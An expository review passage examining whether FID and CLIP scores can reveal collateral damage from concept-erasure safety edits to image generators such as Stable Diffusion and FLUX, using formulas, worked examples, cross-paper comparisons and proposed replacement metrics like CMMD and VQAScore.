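# Whether FID and CLIP scores can detect the hidden costs of safety edits to image generators

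## Safety edits and the two scores used to check them

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Open models such as Stable Diffusion and the newer FLUX can depict a wide range of things because they were trained on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the internet. Those collections include pornography, violence, the work of living artists and pictures of private people, and the models can reproduce all of it. To stop unwanted content from appearing, developers make *safety edits*, which are changes to the model, its training data or the generation process. The most studied kind is *concept erasure* (many papers call it unlearning), which alters a trained model so that it no longer produces a particular thing, style, person or kind of content, called the *target concept*.

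A safety edit should remove its target and leave everything else as it was. To support the claim that everything else is unchanged, developers usually compare the model before the edit (the *base model*) with the model after it (the *edited model*) on two scores, each computed over many images. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how much one set of images differs from another. The CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts. Researchers disagree about how much of an edit's damage these scores can reveal.

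### From prompt to image

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, or embeddings, roughly one per word. A denoiser builds the image in a compressed form called the latent. A decoder then expands the latent into pixels. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that matching images and text receive similar vectors.

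Most of the image generation happens in the denoiser. Developers train it by adding random noise to the latent of a real image and having it predict that noise, using the caption as a guide. To generate an image, the program starts with a latent of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, the program removes some of it, and these two steps repeat, typically a few dozen times.

At every step the prompt enters the denoiser through its *cross-attention* layers:

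$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from locations in the half-finished image. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt. The layer multiplies each word's embedding by one matrix, $W_K$, to get its key and by another, $W_V$, to get its value. Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and softmax converts the match between each query and each key into weights that add up to one. A region that is turning into a dog thus draws mainly on the value of the word "dog". Everything the denoiser receives from the prompt passes through $W_K$ and $W_V$, so they are a natural place to intervene.

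One further device strengthens the influence of the prompt. In *classifier-free guidance*, the denoiser makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of a denoiser with weights $\theta$, and $\alpha > 1$ sets the strength of the push. FLUX has a different denoiser and a second text encoder, but it also turns noise into an image in steps, guided by a prompt.

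### Families of safety edit

The simplest approach in principle is to filter the training data. Developers use a detector to screen out images with objectionable content and train the model on the rest, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenAI did for DALL-E 2. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) note in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* that this approach requires retraining the whole model, so it cannot keep up with new removal requests.

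Closed-form editing is at the other extreme of effort. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) leaves most of the model alone and recalculates the cross-attention matrices in one step, without any gradual training. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, whose own method builds on UCE, write the problem as follows (with $\lambda$ for their weighting symbol):

$$\min_{W'}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert W'e_i^{f}-We_i^{t}\big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\lVert W'e_j^{p}-We_j^{p}\big\rVert^2$$

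$W$ is the old key or value matrix and $W'$ is the new one. The first sum makes the embedding $e_i^f$ of each unwanted word (for example "nudity") produce the output that the embedding $e_i^t$ of a harmless text (for example an empty prompt) used to produce. The second sum keeps the output close to the original for a list of concepts $e_j^p$ that should survive, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this sum. A standard least-squares formula gives $W'$ directly. The second sum explicitly protects only the concepts on the developer's list.

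Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. In Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a frozen copy of the base model, with weights $\theta^*$, supplies the lesson. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses ESD as a point of comparison, contains the loss function, in which the edited model has to predict the following whenever the prompt is the target concept $c$:

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

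This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, so ESD trains the model to move away from the prompt instead of towards it, with strength $\eta$. ESD has two main versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits targets with a clear name, such as an artist. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which a prompt can evoke without naming it. Bui and colleagues tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,703 risky prompts. A nudity detector at its most sensitive setting flagged 16.69 percent of the base model's images, 10.25 percent after ESD-x and 5.32 percent after ESD-u.

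Ordinary fine-tuning often fails against prompts designed to bring back the target concept. On one set of such prompts, Chen and colleagues still detected nudity in 82.67 percent of the images from an ESD model, against 84 percent for the base model. *Adversarial fine-tuning* includes such prompts in training. AdvUnlearn, an influential method of this kind, alternates between searching for a prompt that best recovers the target concept and training the text encoder to resist that prompt. It also uses a separate set of harmless prompts to limit changes to the rest of the model's behavior.

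Other methods leave the weights untouched and intervene while the model generates an image. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a term to the guidance formula that redirects each step away from unsafe content. SAFREE identifies parts of the prompt's embedding that point towards the unwanted content and projects them out before the embedding reaches the denoiser. These are forms of *steering*. Developers can also steer a model by training it further with a reward, as in *FlowErase-RL*. The model generates a group of images for each prompt, an automatic judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring images in each group more likely.

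All of these methods can affect more than their target, because every prompt uses the same cross-attention matrices, denoiser weights and text encoder, and no part of them is used for only one concept. Researchers therefore need to check how an edit affects the rest of the model.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in 2017 to judge an earlier type of image generator. FID compares images generated by the model under test with a *reference set* of images. The calculation takes four steps.

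1. Run every image in both sets through Inception, a neural network for classifying images, and record the activity of one of its last layers. Each image becomes a vector of features (2,048 numbers in the usual version).
2. Average the vectors of each set. This gives two mean vectors, $\mu_r$ for the reference set and $\mu_g$ for the generated set.
3. Work out how the features vary together within each set. This gives two covariance matrices, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$.
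4. Combine the four quantities:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\sqrt{\Sigma_r\Sigma_g}\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. In the second, $\mathrm{Tr}$ (the trace) adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the root is a matrix square root. With a single feature instead of 2,048, the formula becomes $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, which adds the squared difference in means to the squared difference in standard deviations ($\sigma$). Two sets with the same means and covariances have an FID of zero, and a lower FID means the sets are closer. The formula doesn't use the prompts, so FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt.

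### The CLIP score

The CLIP score covers that second comparison. Jack Hessel and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for grading image captions, and researchers on image generation turned it round to grade images. CLIP converts each image $x_i$ into a vector $E_I(x_i)$ and its prompt $y_i$ into a vector $E_T(y_i)$ in the same space. The score is the average cosine of the angle between the two, over $N$ pairs:

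$$\mathrm{CLIP\ score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{E_I(x_i)\cdot E_T(y_i)}{\lVert E_I(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert E_T(y_i)\rVert}$$

A higher CLIP score means that an image matches its prompt more closely. Most papers multiply the score by 100, which puts unedited models a little above 30. This is far below the theoretical maximum of 100, so differences of a point or less often determine which method looks best. Computing the score requires only the images and their prompts, not a reference set.

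### The COCO protocol

Both scores require prompts unrelated to the target concept, and nearly everyone takes them from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes that Microsoft researchers published in 2014. The evaluator uses the edited model to generate one image per caption, commonly 3,000 to 30,000 images in total, and computes both scores on the results.

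Papers differ in the reference images they use for FID. *FlowErase-RL* uses real photographs from COCO, as do Bui and colleagues. The base model then has its own FID, and the evidence is how much the edit changes it. An edit can improve the score if it brings the images closer to photographs. Chen and colleagues instead compare the edited model's images with those the base model produced for COCO prompts, so FID measures how far the edit has moved the output. The base model has no score in this case, and any movement counts against the edit, whether or not a viewer would mind it.

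These choices make published FIDs hard to compare. Both evaluations below used the same two methods to remove nudity or sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| | Chen and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Reference set | base model's images | COCO photographs |
| FID after ESD | 12.18 | 17.14 |
| FID after UCE | 13.64 | 15.98 |

The numbers differ between the two columns, and the order reverses, with ESD doing less harm in the first and UCE in the second. Other details of the two set-ups, such as the version of ESD, may have contributed. Still, a reader who took ESD's figure from one paper and UCE's from the other could reach a different conclusion depending on which paper supplied which figure.

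FID also depends on the number of images. The covariance matrix for its 2,048 features has about two million distinct entries, and a few thousand images are too few to estimate them well. The resulting error raises FID, even between two samples from the same model. *FlowErase-RL* reports an FID of 21.98 for the unedited FLUX.1 Schnell on 30,000 COCO prompts and 43.55 on 10,000. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the reference set may have shrunk too. The paper also reports an FID of 34.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 10,000 prompts, about twice the figures that Bui and colleagues obtained for edited versions of the same model.

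CLIP scores can be compared across papers somewhat more reliably than FID scores, though still not well. For unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO captions, *FlowErase-RL* reports 33.11, Chen and colleagues measured 30.97, and *FlowErase-OPD*, a follow-up to *FlowErase-RL* from largely the same group (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reports 31.08. This two-point spread is larger than most of the differences researchers use to rank erasure methods. CLIP exists in several versions with different scales, which may explain part of the spread. For both scores, then, the only safe comparison is between a base model and edited models that the same team tested with the same procedure.

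### Current practice

Kim and Qi describe FID and the CLIP score as the usual measures of whether an edited model has kept its general abilities, and COCO as the usual source of prompts. Recent papers on new methods follow this practice. Chen and colleagues list two measures under "Knowledge Preservation" in their main results, FID and CLIP score. *FlowErase-RL* also tests whether the edited model can still generate other objects, but for nudity and Van Gogh's style, its numerical evidence of preservation is the two scores on COCO.

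Sun and colleagues rely even more heavily on FID and CLIP scores. Their method removes twelve concepts from FLUX at once: nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and golf balls. Earlier work erased one of these objects and checked whether the model could still generate the other nine. That check doesn't apply when all ten are erased, so the team left it out. The remaining evidence is an FID of 42.05, against 43.55 for the base model, and a CLIP score of 31.25, against 31.22. Both scores improved slightly, which would usually be read as showing that the edit did no harm.

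Both of these FLUX methods use COCO prompts in training, so testing them on COCO checks the behavior they were most trained to preserve. The reward in *FlowErase-RL* includes the CLIP similarity between an image and its prompt, and some of the harmless prompts in its training come from COCO. After the edit to remove nudity, the model's CLIP score on COCO rose from 31.33 to 32.57. Because the edit trained the model to raise this similarity on this kind of prompt, the gain is weak evidence about anything else, including whether the model follows prompts better in general. Sun and colleagues also use COCO captions during training, to keep the edited model close to the base model.

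### The case for the two scores

Researchers use the scores mostly out of custom, and few defend them at length, but there are serious arguments for them. The scores are computed automatically, without human judges. Most researchers in the field know roughly what the numbers mean, and the code is freely available. The scores also allow very different methods to be compared in one table. Chen and colleagues compared eight earlier methods this way, from closed-form edits to steering.

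More importantly, they don't require an evaluator to guess where the damage is. A test of whether a model can still draw donkeys detects damage only to donkeys. Nobody can test every concept, and Bui and colleagues note that no classifier could recognise everything a generator can produce. In one experiment, they generated 200 images per concept from each model. At that rate, testing the 3,000 common English words they used elsewhere in the paper would take 600,000 images per model. COCO captions mention people, animals, food, furniture, streets and sport in ordinary combinations, so an evaluator doesn't have to decide beforehand which of these might be damaged.

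The two scores also take little compute and can reveal a general collapse in a model without a special audit. When Chen and colleagues used a method called MACE to erase seven kinds of harmful content at once, its FID reached 56.33, compared with 12.11 for their own method, and its CLIP score fell from 30.97 to 21.66. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) obtained an FID of 181.1 for MACE after using it to remove artistic styles. In the same test, a model that answers questions about images found the requested content in only about 1 percent of MACE's pictures for unrelated prompts.

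### Early doubts among erasure researchers

The doubts concern damage short of collapse, and some came from people who build erasure methods. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, declined to use FID, citing concerns that outside limited datasets it fails to reflect the diversity of images. They used the CLIP score instead, but concluded that it is not appropriate for evaluating erasure. When they erased the Eiffel Tower with four methods, they judged by eye that the tower was gone in every case, yet the CLIP scores for Eiffel Tower prompts fell from 0.256 to anywhere between 0.111 for ESD and 0.213 for UCE (on the scale without the factor of 100). ESD did best if a lower score means better erasure, but its images had nothing to do with the prompt, while UCE produced views of Paris and Fuchi and Takagi's own method produced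 other towers.

Fuchi and Takagi had an interest in this conclusion, since their method scored 0.212 and would have lost the comparison. The example also concerns the target concept more than the survival of everything else. Their second, broader argument is that the proper standard is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, because only such a model shows what the rest should look like once the target is gone. The base model is a poor substitute because it drew Tokyo Tower in the wrong shape even before it was edited. If they are right, an FID against the base model's images penalises departures from its mistakes as well as real losses. They concede that retraining a large model just to get reference images is impractical, and they mainly inspected images instead.

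Bui and colleagues took a more moderate position in the same year. They write that FID may not be sufficient for evaluating erasure. They consider the CLIP score the most suitable measure available for the narrower purpose of telling whether a given concept is present in an image. However, they claim that CLIP's training data contained no sexual or otherwise unsafe images, which makes it unreliable for that content.

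Their use of the score also differs from the COCO protocol. For each concept $c$, they generated $k=200$ images with the base model and 200 with the edited model from the same starting noise, and computed the average drop:

$$\delta(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(S_{\mathrm{base},i,c}-S_{\mathrm{edited},i,c}\big)$$

$S$ is the CLIP similarity between image $i$ and the name of the concept. A large $\delta(c)$ means that the edit has damaged that concept. Erasing "garbage truck" caused a large drop for "boat", "car" and "bus" and a small one for "women" or "a photo". The usual CLIP score uses the same similarity, but Bui and colleagues measured it separately for each concept, while the COCO protocol averages it over thousands of mixed captions. Even so, to show that their own nudity edit preserved the rest of the model, they reported an FID on 30,000 COCO images.

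George and colleagues describe FID as a coarse aggregate and warn that such scores can easily miss damage to concepts close to the target. They still reported FID, but they also measured related concepts separately and used FADE, a newer distance that compares the edited model with one trained without the unwanted data. In their tests on artistic styles, UCE had a worse FID than DUO, a method that trains on preferences between images (14.8 against 9.0). But UCE's retention of related styles was 93 percent, compared with 49 percent for DUO. This was partly because UCE erased less, with a forgetting score of 29 percent against DUO's 56 percent.

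## What the two scores can register, worked out in numbers

Much of what FID and the CLIP score can reveal about a safety edit follows from their formulas, as the small worked examples below show. The examples use one image feature instead of FID's 2,048 and express it in standard deviations, so the resulting FIDs can be compared with each other but not with published ones.

### Damage to a small share of images

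Suppose the reference set consists of the base model's images, and the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among them. An edit damages a share $p$ of the images, moving each by $d$ standard deviations, and leaves the others alone. The mean of the edited set is then $pd$. Its variance is $1+p(1-p)d^2$, because the gap between damaged and undamaged images adds to the original spread. The one-feature version of FID becomes:

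$$\mathrm{FID}=p^2d^2+\left(\sqrt{1+p(1-p)d^2}-1\right)^2$$

The CLIP score is an average over images, so it changes in proportion to $p$. The following table assumes that $d=3$ and that each damaged image's CLIP score falls from 0.31 to 0.20.

| Share of images damaged | FID | Fall in average CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.00 | 0.1100 |
| 50% | 2.89 | 0.0550 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.0110 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.0011 |

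When the damage affects one image in a hundred instead of every image, the fall in the CLIP score is 100 times smaller and FID is more than 3,000 times smaller. When the share of damaged images, $p$, is small, FID is roughly $p^2d^2(1+d^2/4)$, so it shrinks with the square of that share. FID shrinks more slowly if the damage puts images very far from anything the base model produces. With $d=30$, for example, the same change reduces FID from 900 to 4.7.

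A damaged concept's CLIP score can realistically fall by 0.11. When Fuchi and Takagi erased the Eiffel Tower with ESD, the score for Tokyo Tower fell from 0.283 to 0.177, while the score for a triumphal arch fell only from 0.286 to 0.274. If one caption in a hundred were for Tokyo Tower and the rest were unaffected, the average would fall by 0.0011, or 0.11 points on the scale that multiplies scores by 100. Different teams report scores for the same unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 that vary by two points on that scale. With 30,000 images, the drop in the average may well exceed sampling error, but a slight gain on the other captions would cancel it.

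The share $p$ depends on the test captions as well as on the edit. If no caption mentions a donkey, an edit could ruin every donkey the model draws without changing either score.

FID also gives a lot of weight to slight changes that affect every image. An edit that moves all images by a tenth of a standard deviation has an FID of 0.01, over three times the FID of an edit that severely damages one image in a hundred. The first edit gets a worse score even though a viewer might not notice any difference.

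Sampling error makes small differences even harder to detect. In *What FID Hides* (2026), Hao Chen compared pairs of samples from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The true distance between such samples is zero, but FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per sample and 1.99 with 25,000. Much of this error affects the base and edited models equally, so it cancels out when an evaluator compares them. Some remains because the size of the error depends on the model, as Min Jin Chong and David Forsyth showed in 2020 (summarised in *TRIG*, 2026).

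FID can still detect large losses. In another experiment, Hao Chen removed two of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 and half of the 200 kinds in a more varied collection, Tiny-ImageNet. With only 200 images per sample, a statistical test based on FID detected the loss in 93 and 94 percent of trials, the highest rates among the eight methods compared. Losing one concept among thousands is a much smaller change, and these results don't show whether FID would detect it.

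### Images that don't match their prompts

FID is calculated without the prompts, so it would not change if an evaluator randomly shuffled which image went with which prompt. A giraffe image could be paired with a prompt for a pizza, and the means and covariances that FID compares would stay the same.

The CLIP score would fall sharply in the pizza example, because CLIP is good at recognising which things an image contains. It is much less reliable about how they are arranged. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, using over 50,000 cases, most of them from annotated photographs. The main tasks pair an image with a correct caption and a version with two parts swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". A model passes if it scores the correct caption higher, so guessing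 would succeed half the time. CLIP passed in 62 percent of cases when the captions swapped the attributes of two objects, 61 percent for verbs and 56 percent for spatial relations. BLIP, another model that compares images and text, reached 88 percent on attributes, so the task isn't unreasonably hard.

The likely explanation is that CLIP was trained to match each image with its own caption among many unrelated ones, and a list of the objects in the picture is usually enough for that. Consistent with this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that most models became only slightly worse at matching COCO captions with images when the words in the captions were shuffled.

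These tests compare different captions for the same image, whereas evaluating an edited model requires comparing different images for the same caption. Winoground, a smaller test with two images and two captions per case, covers both situations. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that models like CLIP do only slightly better than chance on it and are also unreliable at counting and negation. So an edited model could make the jacket blue instead of the sky, or draw three dogs instead of two, with little effect on its CLIP score.

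FID is unlikely to make up for this. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that FID responds to only one object in images with several prominent ones, probably because Inception learned to name a single object per picture. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) studies whether generators can combine familiar attributes in new ways. It relies mainly on a separate classifier for each attribute, because standard scores capture overall image quality.

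### A change in who appears

A demographic shift can occur without any single image being wrong. Suppose a set of images shows one person each, and half of them are women. On some feature the women form one cluster and the men another, three standard deviations apart, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1. An edit then reduces the share of women to 30 percent. The mean of the whole set moves by $0.2\times3=0.6$, and its standard deviation falls from 1.80 to 1.70:

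$$\mathrm{FID}=0.6^2+(1.80-1.70)^2\approx0.37$$

This is larger than the figure for severe damage to one image in ten, but it applies only when every image shows a person whose gender the prompt leaves open. If only one image in ten does, and the rest lie midway between the two clusters, also with a standard deviation of 1, the mean moves by 0.06 and the standard deviation hardly changes. FID is then 0.0036, about a hundredth of its previous value.

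The clusters may also be closer together than the example assumes. Inception was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with no category for people or faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used heat maps to show which areas of generated portraits most affect FID. These areas mostly lay outside the face, where Inception detected objects that ImageNet does have categories for, such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models* (2023) describes generated faces with distorted eyes that FID did not detect. If the clusters are only one standard deviation apart, the shift from 50 to 30 percent produces an FID of 0.04 even when every image shows a person.

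Still, Inception's features contain some information about who is in the picture. *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions* (2023) used the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a relative of FID computed from the same features. KID was higher between portraits of two ethnic groups than between two samples of the same group, though hair, clothing or background may account for part of that difference. FID can therefore respond to a demographic shift, but the response may be weak and doesn't identify the cause.

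A picture of a man and a picture of a woman both satisfy the prompt "a person". If CLIP gives both the same score, the average CLIP score stays the same whatever the proportion of men to women.

In practice CLIP often scores images of men and women differently for the same prompt, so the average score can rise when women become rarer. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) found that images of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher on average than images of female ones for the prompt "doctor", and 0.061 lower for "nurse". At that rate, a drop in the share of women from 50 to 30 percent raises the average score for "doctor" slightly, by $0.2\times0.02=0.004$. At the extreme, a model that showed only male doctors and female nurses scored over 5 percent higher than a balanced one.

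A larger study tested the CLIP score in its original use, grading image captions. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) collected 92,049 images of men and women with 179 professions, activities and objects. For each image, they checked whether CLIP scored a caption with the correct gender higher than one with the wrong gender. For 55 percent of these concepts, CLIP's accuracy differed significantly between images of men and images of women.

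They then compared a gender-biased captioning model with a debiased version. The two had the same average CLIP score on the team's own images (66.2) and almost the same on COCO (76.3 and 76.2). But on CIDEr, which measures word overlap with human captions, the biased model scored 132.2 on COCO and the debiased one scored 147.0.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a captioning model with the CLIP score as its reward. The score on their images rose from 69.7 to 72.7, but the rate of gender errors rose from 6.3 to 6.8 percent. That increase is small, but it is relevant to methods such as *FlowErase-RL*, whose reward for the image generator includes CLIP similarity.

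### Damage that improves FID

The reference set in the examples so far came from the base model, so FID could only rise. When the reference set is real photographs, damage can also lower FID.

Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 in the photographs and 0.5 in the base model's images, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The base model's FID is $0.5^2=0.25$. An edit then moves one image in ten by three standard deviations, toward the photographs' mean and well past it. The overall mean falls to 0.2 and the standard deviation rises to 1.35, so FID falls to $0.2^2+0.35^2\approx0.16$. The same damage that produced an FID of 0.21 against the base model's images now appears as an improvement. A demographic shift can also lower FID. If 30 percent of the people in the photographs are women, an edit that reduces the model's share from 50 to 30 percent lowers its FID from 0.37 to zero.

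FID has also improved as images got worse in experiments with real generators. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) used Muse, a Google model that assembles an image from tokens, which are codes for small parts of the picture. They gave each token a 20 percent chance of being replaced with a random one, which visibly damaged the images. Yet FID, measured against 30,000 COCO photographs, improved from 21.40 to 18.02. They found the same pattern with images from Stable Diffusion. FID does rise with simpler damage such as blur or added noise, as Heusel and colleagues showed when they introduced the score.

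In a second experiment, human raters compared the full Muse model with a version that stopped after fewer refinement steps. Three raters judged each pair of images, across 1,633 prompts. A majority preferred the full model's image in 92.5 percent of pairs and the shortened model's in 6.9 percent, but the shortened model had the better FID (18.42 against 21.40). The raters and FID used different prompts, which weakens the comparison somewhat, but the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain such a wide gap in preferences.

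FID can also improve because the mix of images changes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, an earlier type of generator, and selected 50,000 of them to minimise FID. They did this for five subjects, including faces, cats and cars. FID fell by 42 to 72 percent, but the selected images did not look clearly better. A safety edit also changes the mix of images, which may explain part of any change in FID.

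Loss of variety is another possible cause. To imitate a mild loss, Hao Chen moved the features of real images 10 percent closer to their average. FID improved slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43. A much larger test used 100 pairs of samples, each pairing a mild loss of variety with a severe one. The severe case had the worse FID in only 27 pairs, fewer than the 50 expected by chance.

The reference set partly determines how often such reversals occur. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, a 2026 study of six image collections, found that FID tends to track quality when the reference images are similar, but can worsen as quality improves when they vary widely. COCO's everyday scenes are varied, so FID scores computed against them may be a less reliable measure of quality.

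Using the base model's images as the reference set rules out a false improvement, though FID then penalises harmless changes too.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run or adjusting its settings, and they regard very high values as a quite reliable sign of failed training. They advise caution when comparing models with different designs or training. An edited model has the same design as its base model but has usually been trained differently, so it falls somewhere between these cases.

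### Proposed repairs

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the two scores. Some change the image features that go into FID, some change the distance between the two sets of features, and some replace the CLIP score with questions about the image. The three best-known examples are:

- **FID with DINOv2 features.** DINOv2 is a network from Meta that learned from a large and varied collection of images without labels. The distance formula stays the same.
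- **CMMD.** This score uses CLIP's image features and a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy.
- **VQAScore.** A model that can answer questions about images receives the generated image and a question asking whether it shows what the prompt describes. The score is the probability of the answer "yes".

They compare as follows on the four problems.

| | Small share of images | Mismatch with prompt | Demographic shift | False improvement |
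|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID with DINOv2 features | not solved | not solved | depends on the features | largely solved |
| CMMD | not solved, but needs fewer images | not solved | depends on the features | solved in published tests |
| VQAScore | not solved | partly solved | not solved | no reference set |

The main evidence for DINOv2 comes from Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They showed over 1,000 participants images from 41 generators, mixed with real photographs, and asked whether each image was real. From 207,000 responses they calculated how often each generator's images fooled people. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human results, and FID systematically underrated diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. When DINOv2 replaced Inception, the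 scores largely agreed with the human results. The study covered unedited models and measured realism, so it doesn't show how well DINOv2 would detect the side effects of an edit. Stein and colleagues also note that the DINOv2 version gives more weight to realism than to variety, and one model with visibly less varied images still scored very well.

CMMD replaces both the features and the distance. For two sets of images with features $x$ and $y$, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is:

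$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two images' features are, from 0 to 1, and each expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs of images. The distance is large when images resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. In both Muse experiments, CMMD matched human judgement. It rose from 0.721 to 1.190 when Jayasumana and colleagues scrambled the tokens, and it was worse for the shortened model (0.951). It also gave stable results with small samples, whereas FID needed more than 20,000 images.

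CMMD also responds weakly to damage in a small share of images. If a share $p$ of the images changes and the base model's images are the reference set, the squared distance is exactly $p^2$ times what it would be if all the images had changed in the same way. CMMD multiplies the squared distance by 1,000, so its maximum is 2,000. Damage to one image in a hundred can therefore add at most 0.2, however severe it is, which is less than the 0.23 difference between the full and shortened Muse models.

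It is less clear whether the features or the distance matter more. Stein and colleagues found that different distances ranked the models almost identically when they used the same features, which suggests that the features matter more. The comparison of the full and shortened Muse models suggests the same, because KID, which applies the maximum mean discrepancy to Inception features, also gave the shortened model a better score.

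FID compares only the means and covariances of two sets of image features, so it cannot detect any other difference between them. Jayasumana and colleagues moved four clusters of points further and further apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed, and the Fréchet distance stayed at zero. Hao Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until their features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. This shows that a good FID doesn't guarantee good images, although a safety edit is unlikely to produce a similar result by accident, because Chen had to optimise the images deliberately.

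Proposals from 2026 address parts of this. *MIND* keeps Inception's features but uses a distance that needs fewer images and is harder to fool in this way. Hao Chen proposes ZID, which combines six statistics and can indicate whether the generated images vary too little or too much, which would be useful for assessing edits that reduce variety. ZID also tests whether the two sets of images differ at all, but this is less informative because a safety edit is supposed to change the model.

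*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) shows that deliberate optimisation can improve Inception-based scores without making images look better, and recommends combining several sets of features. It adds that every automatic measure misses whatever its features miss. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that CLIP and DINO features still compress the whole image into one summary and largely ignore texture and sharpness.

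A distance between two sets of images cannot detect a mismatch with the prompt, because the calculation doesn't include the prompts. VQAScore, which was designed for complex prompts, processes the prompt and image together, so word order can affect the score. But averaging VQAScore over images dilutes local damage, as it does with the CLIP score.

VQAScore also has demographic biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tested it alongside other models that researchers use to grade or reward image generators. VQAScore ranked images of White people above images of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. Across the models, scores for prompts that named an occupation followed the share of women in that occupation in the United States. An edit that made a generator's images more stereotypical could therefore raise the generator's score.

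Removing such biases from a score doesn't enable it to detect a demographic shift. *Bias Begets Bias* proposes a corrected CLIP score that stays roughly constant whatever the ratio of men to women. This is fairer to a balanced model, but it also means the score can't show whether an edit has changed the ratio. An evaluator has to count the men and women in the images to find that out.

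## Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4: lost colours, counts and positions

An edit that removes nudity should not affect a prompt like "a green banana and a brown dog". Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (*Erasure or Erosion?*, 2026) tried this prompt on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited in different ways to remove nudity. Some versions left out one of the two objects, and some put a colour on the wrong one.

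The worked examples suggest that FID and the CLIP score could miss such failures. We can check this because the team measured both scores, as well as compositional ability, for 17 edited versions of the same base model. The versions come from 16 methods, including UCE, ESD, MACE, AdvUnlearn, EAP (proposed by Bui and colleagues) and one steering method, SAFREE. All the prompts for measuring compositional ability were harmless.

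### How the two benchmarks score an image

The team used two collections of test prompts. The larger, *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), has eight categories of 300 prompts each. The last column below shows how well each category's automatic score agreed with human ratings, as a rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

| Category | Example | Scoring tool | Agreement with people |
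|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | a green bench and a red car | questions to BLIP | 0.80 |
| Shape | a rectangular clock and a long bench | questions to BLIP | 0.38 |
| Texture | a rubber ball and a plastic bottle | questions to BLIP | 0.70 |
| 2D position | a girl on the left of a horse | object detector | 0.51 |
| 3D position | a cat in front of a chair | object detector and depth estimate | 0.43 |
| Number | one pear and three knives | object detector | 0.53 |
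| Non-spatial relation | people or things that hold, watch or wear something | CLIP score | 0.32 |
| Complex | a room with a blue chair, a black table and yellow curtains | average of BLIP, detector and CLIP | 0.39 |

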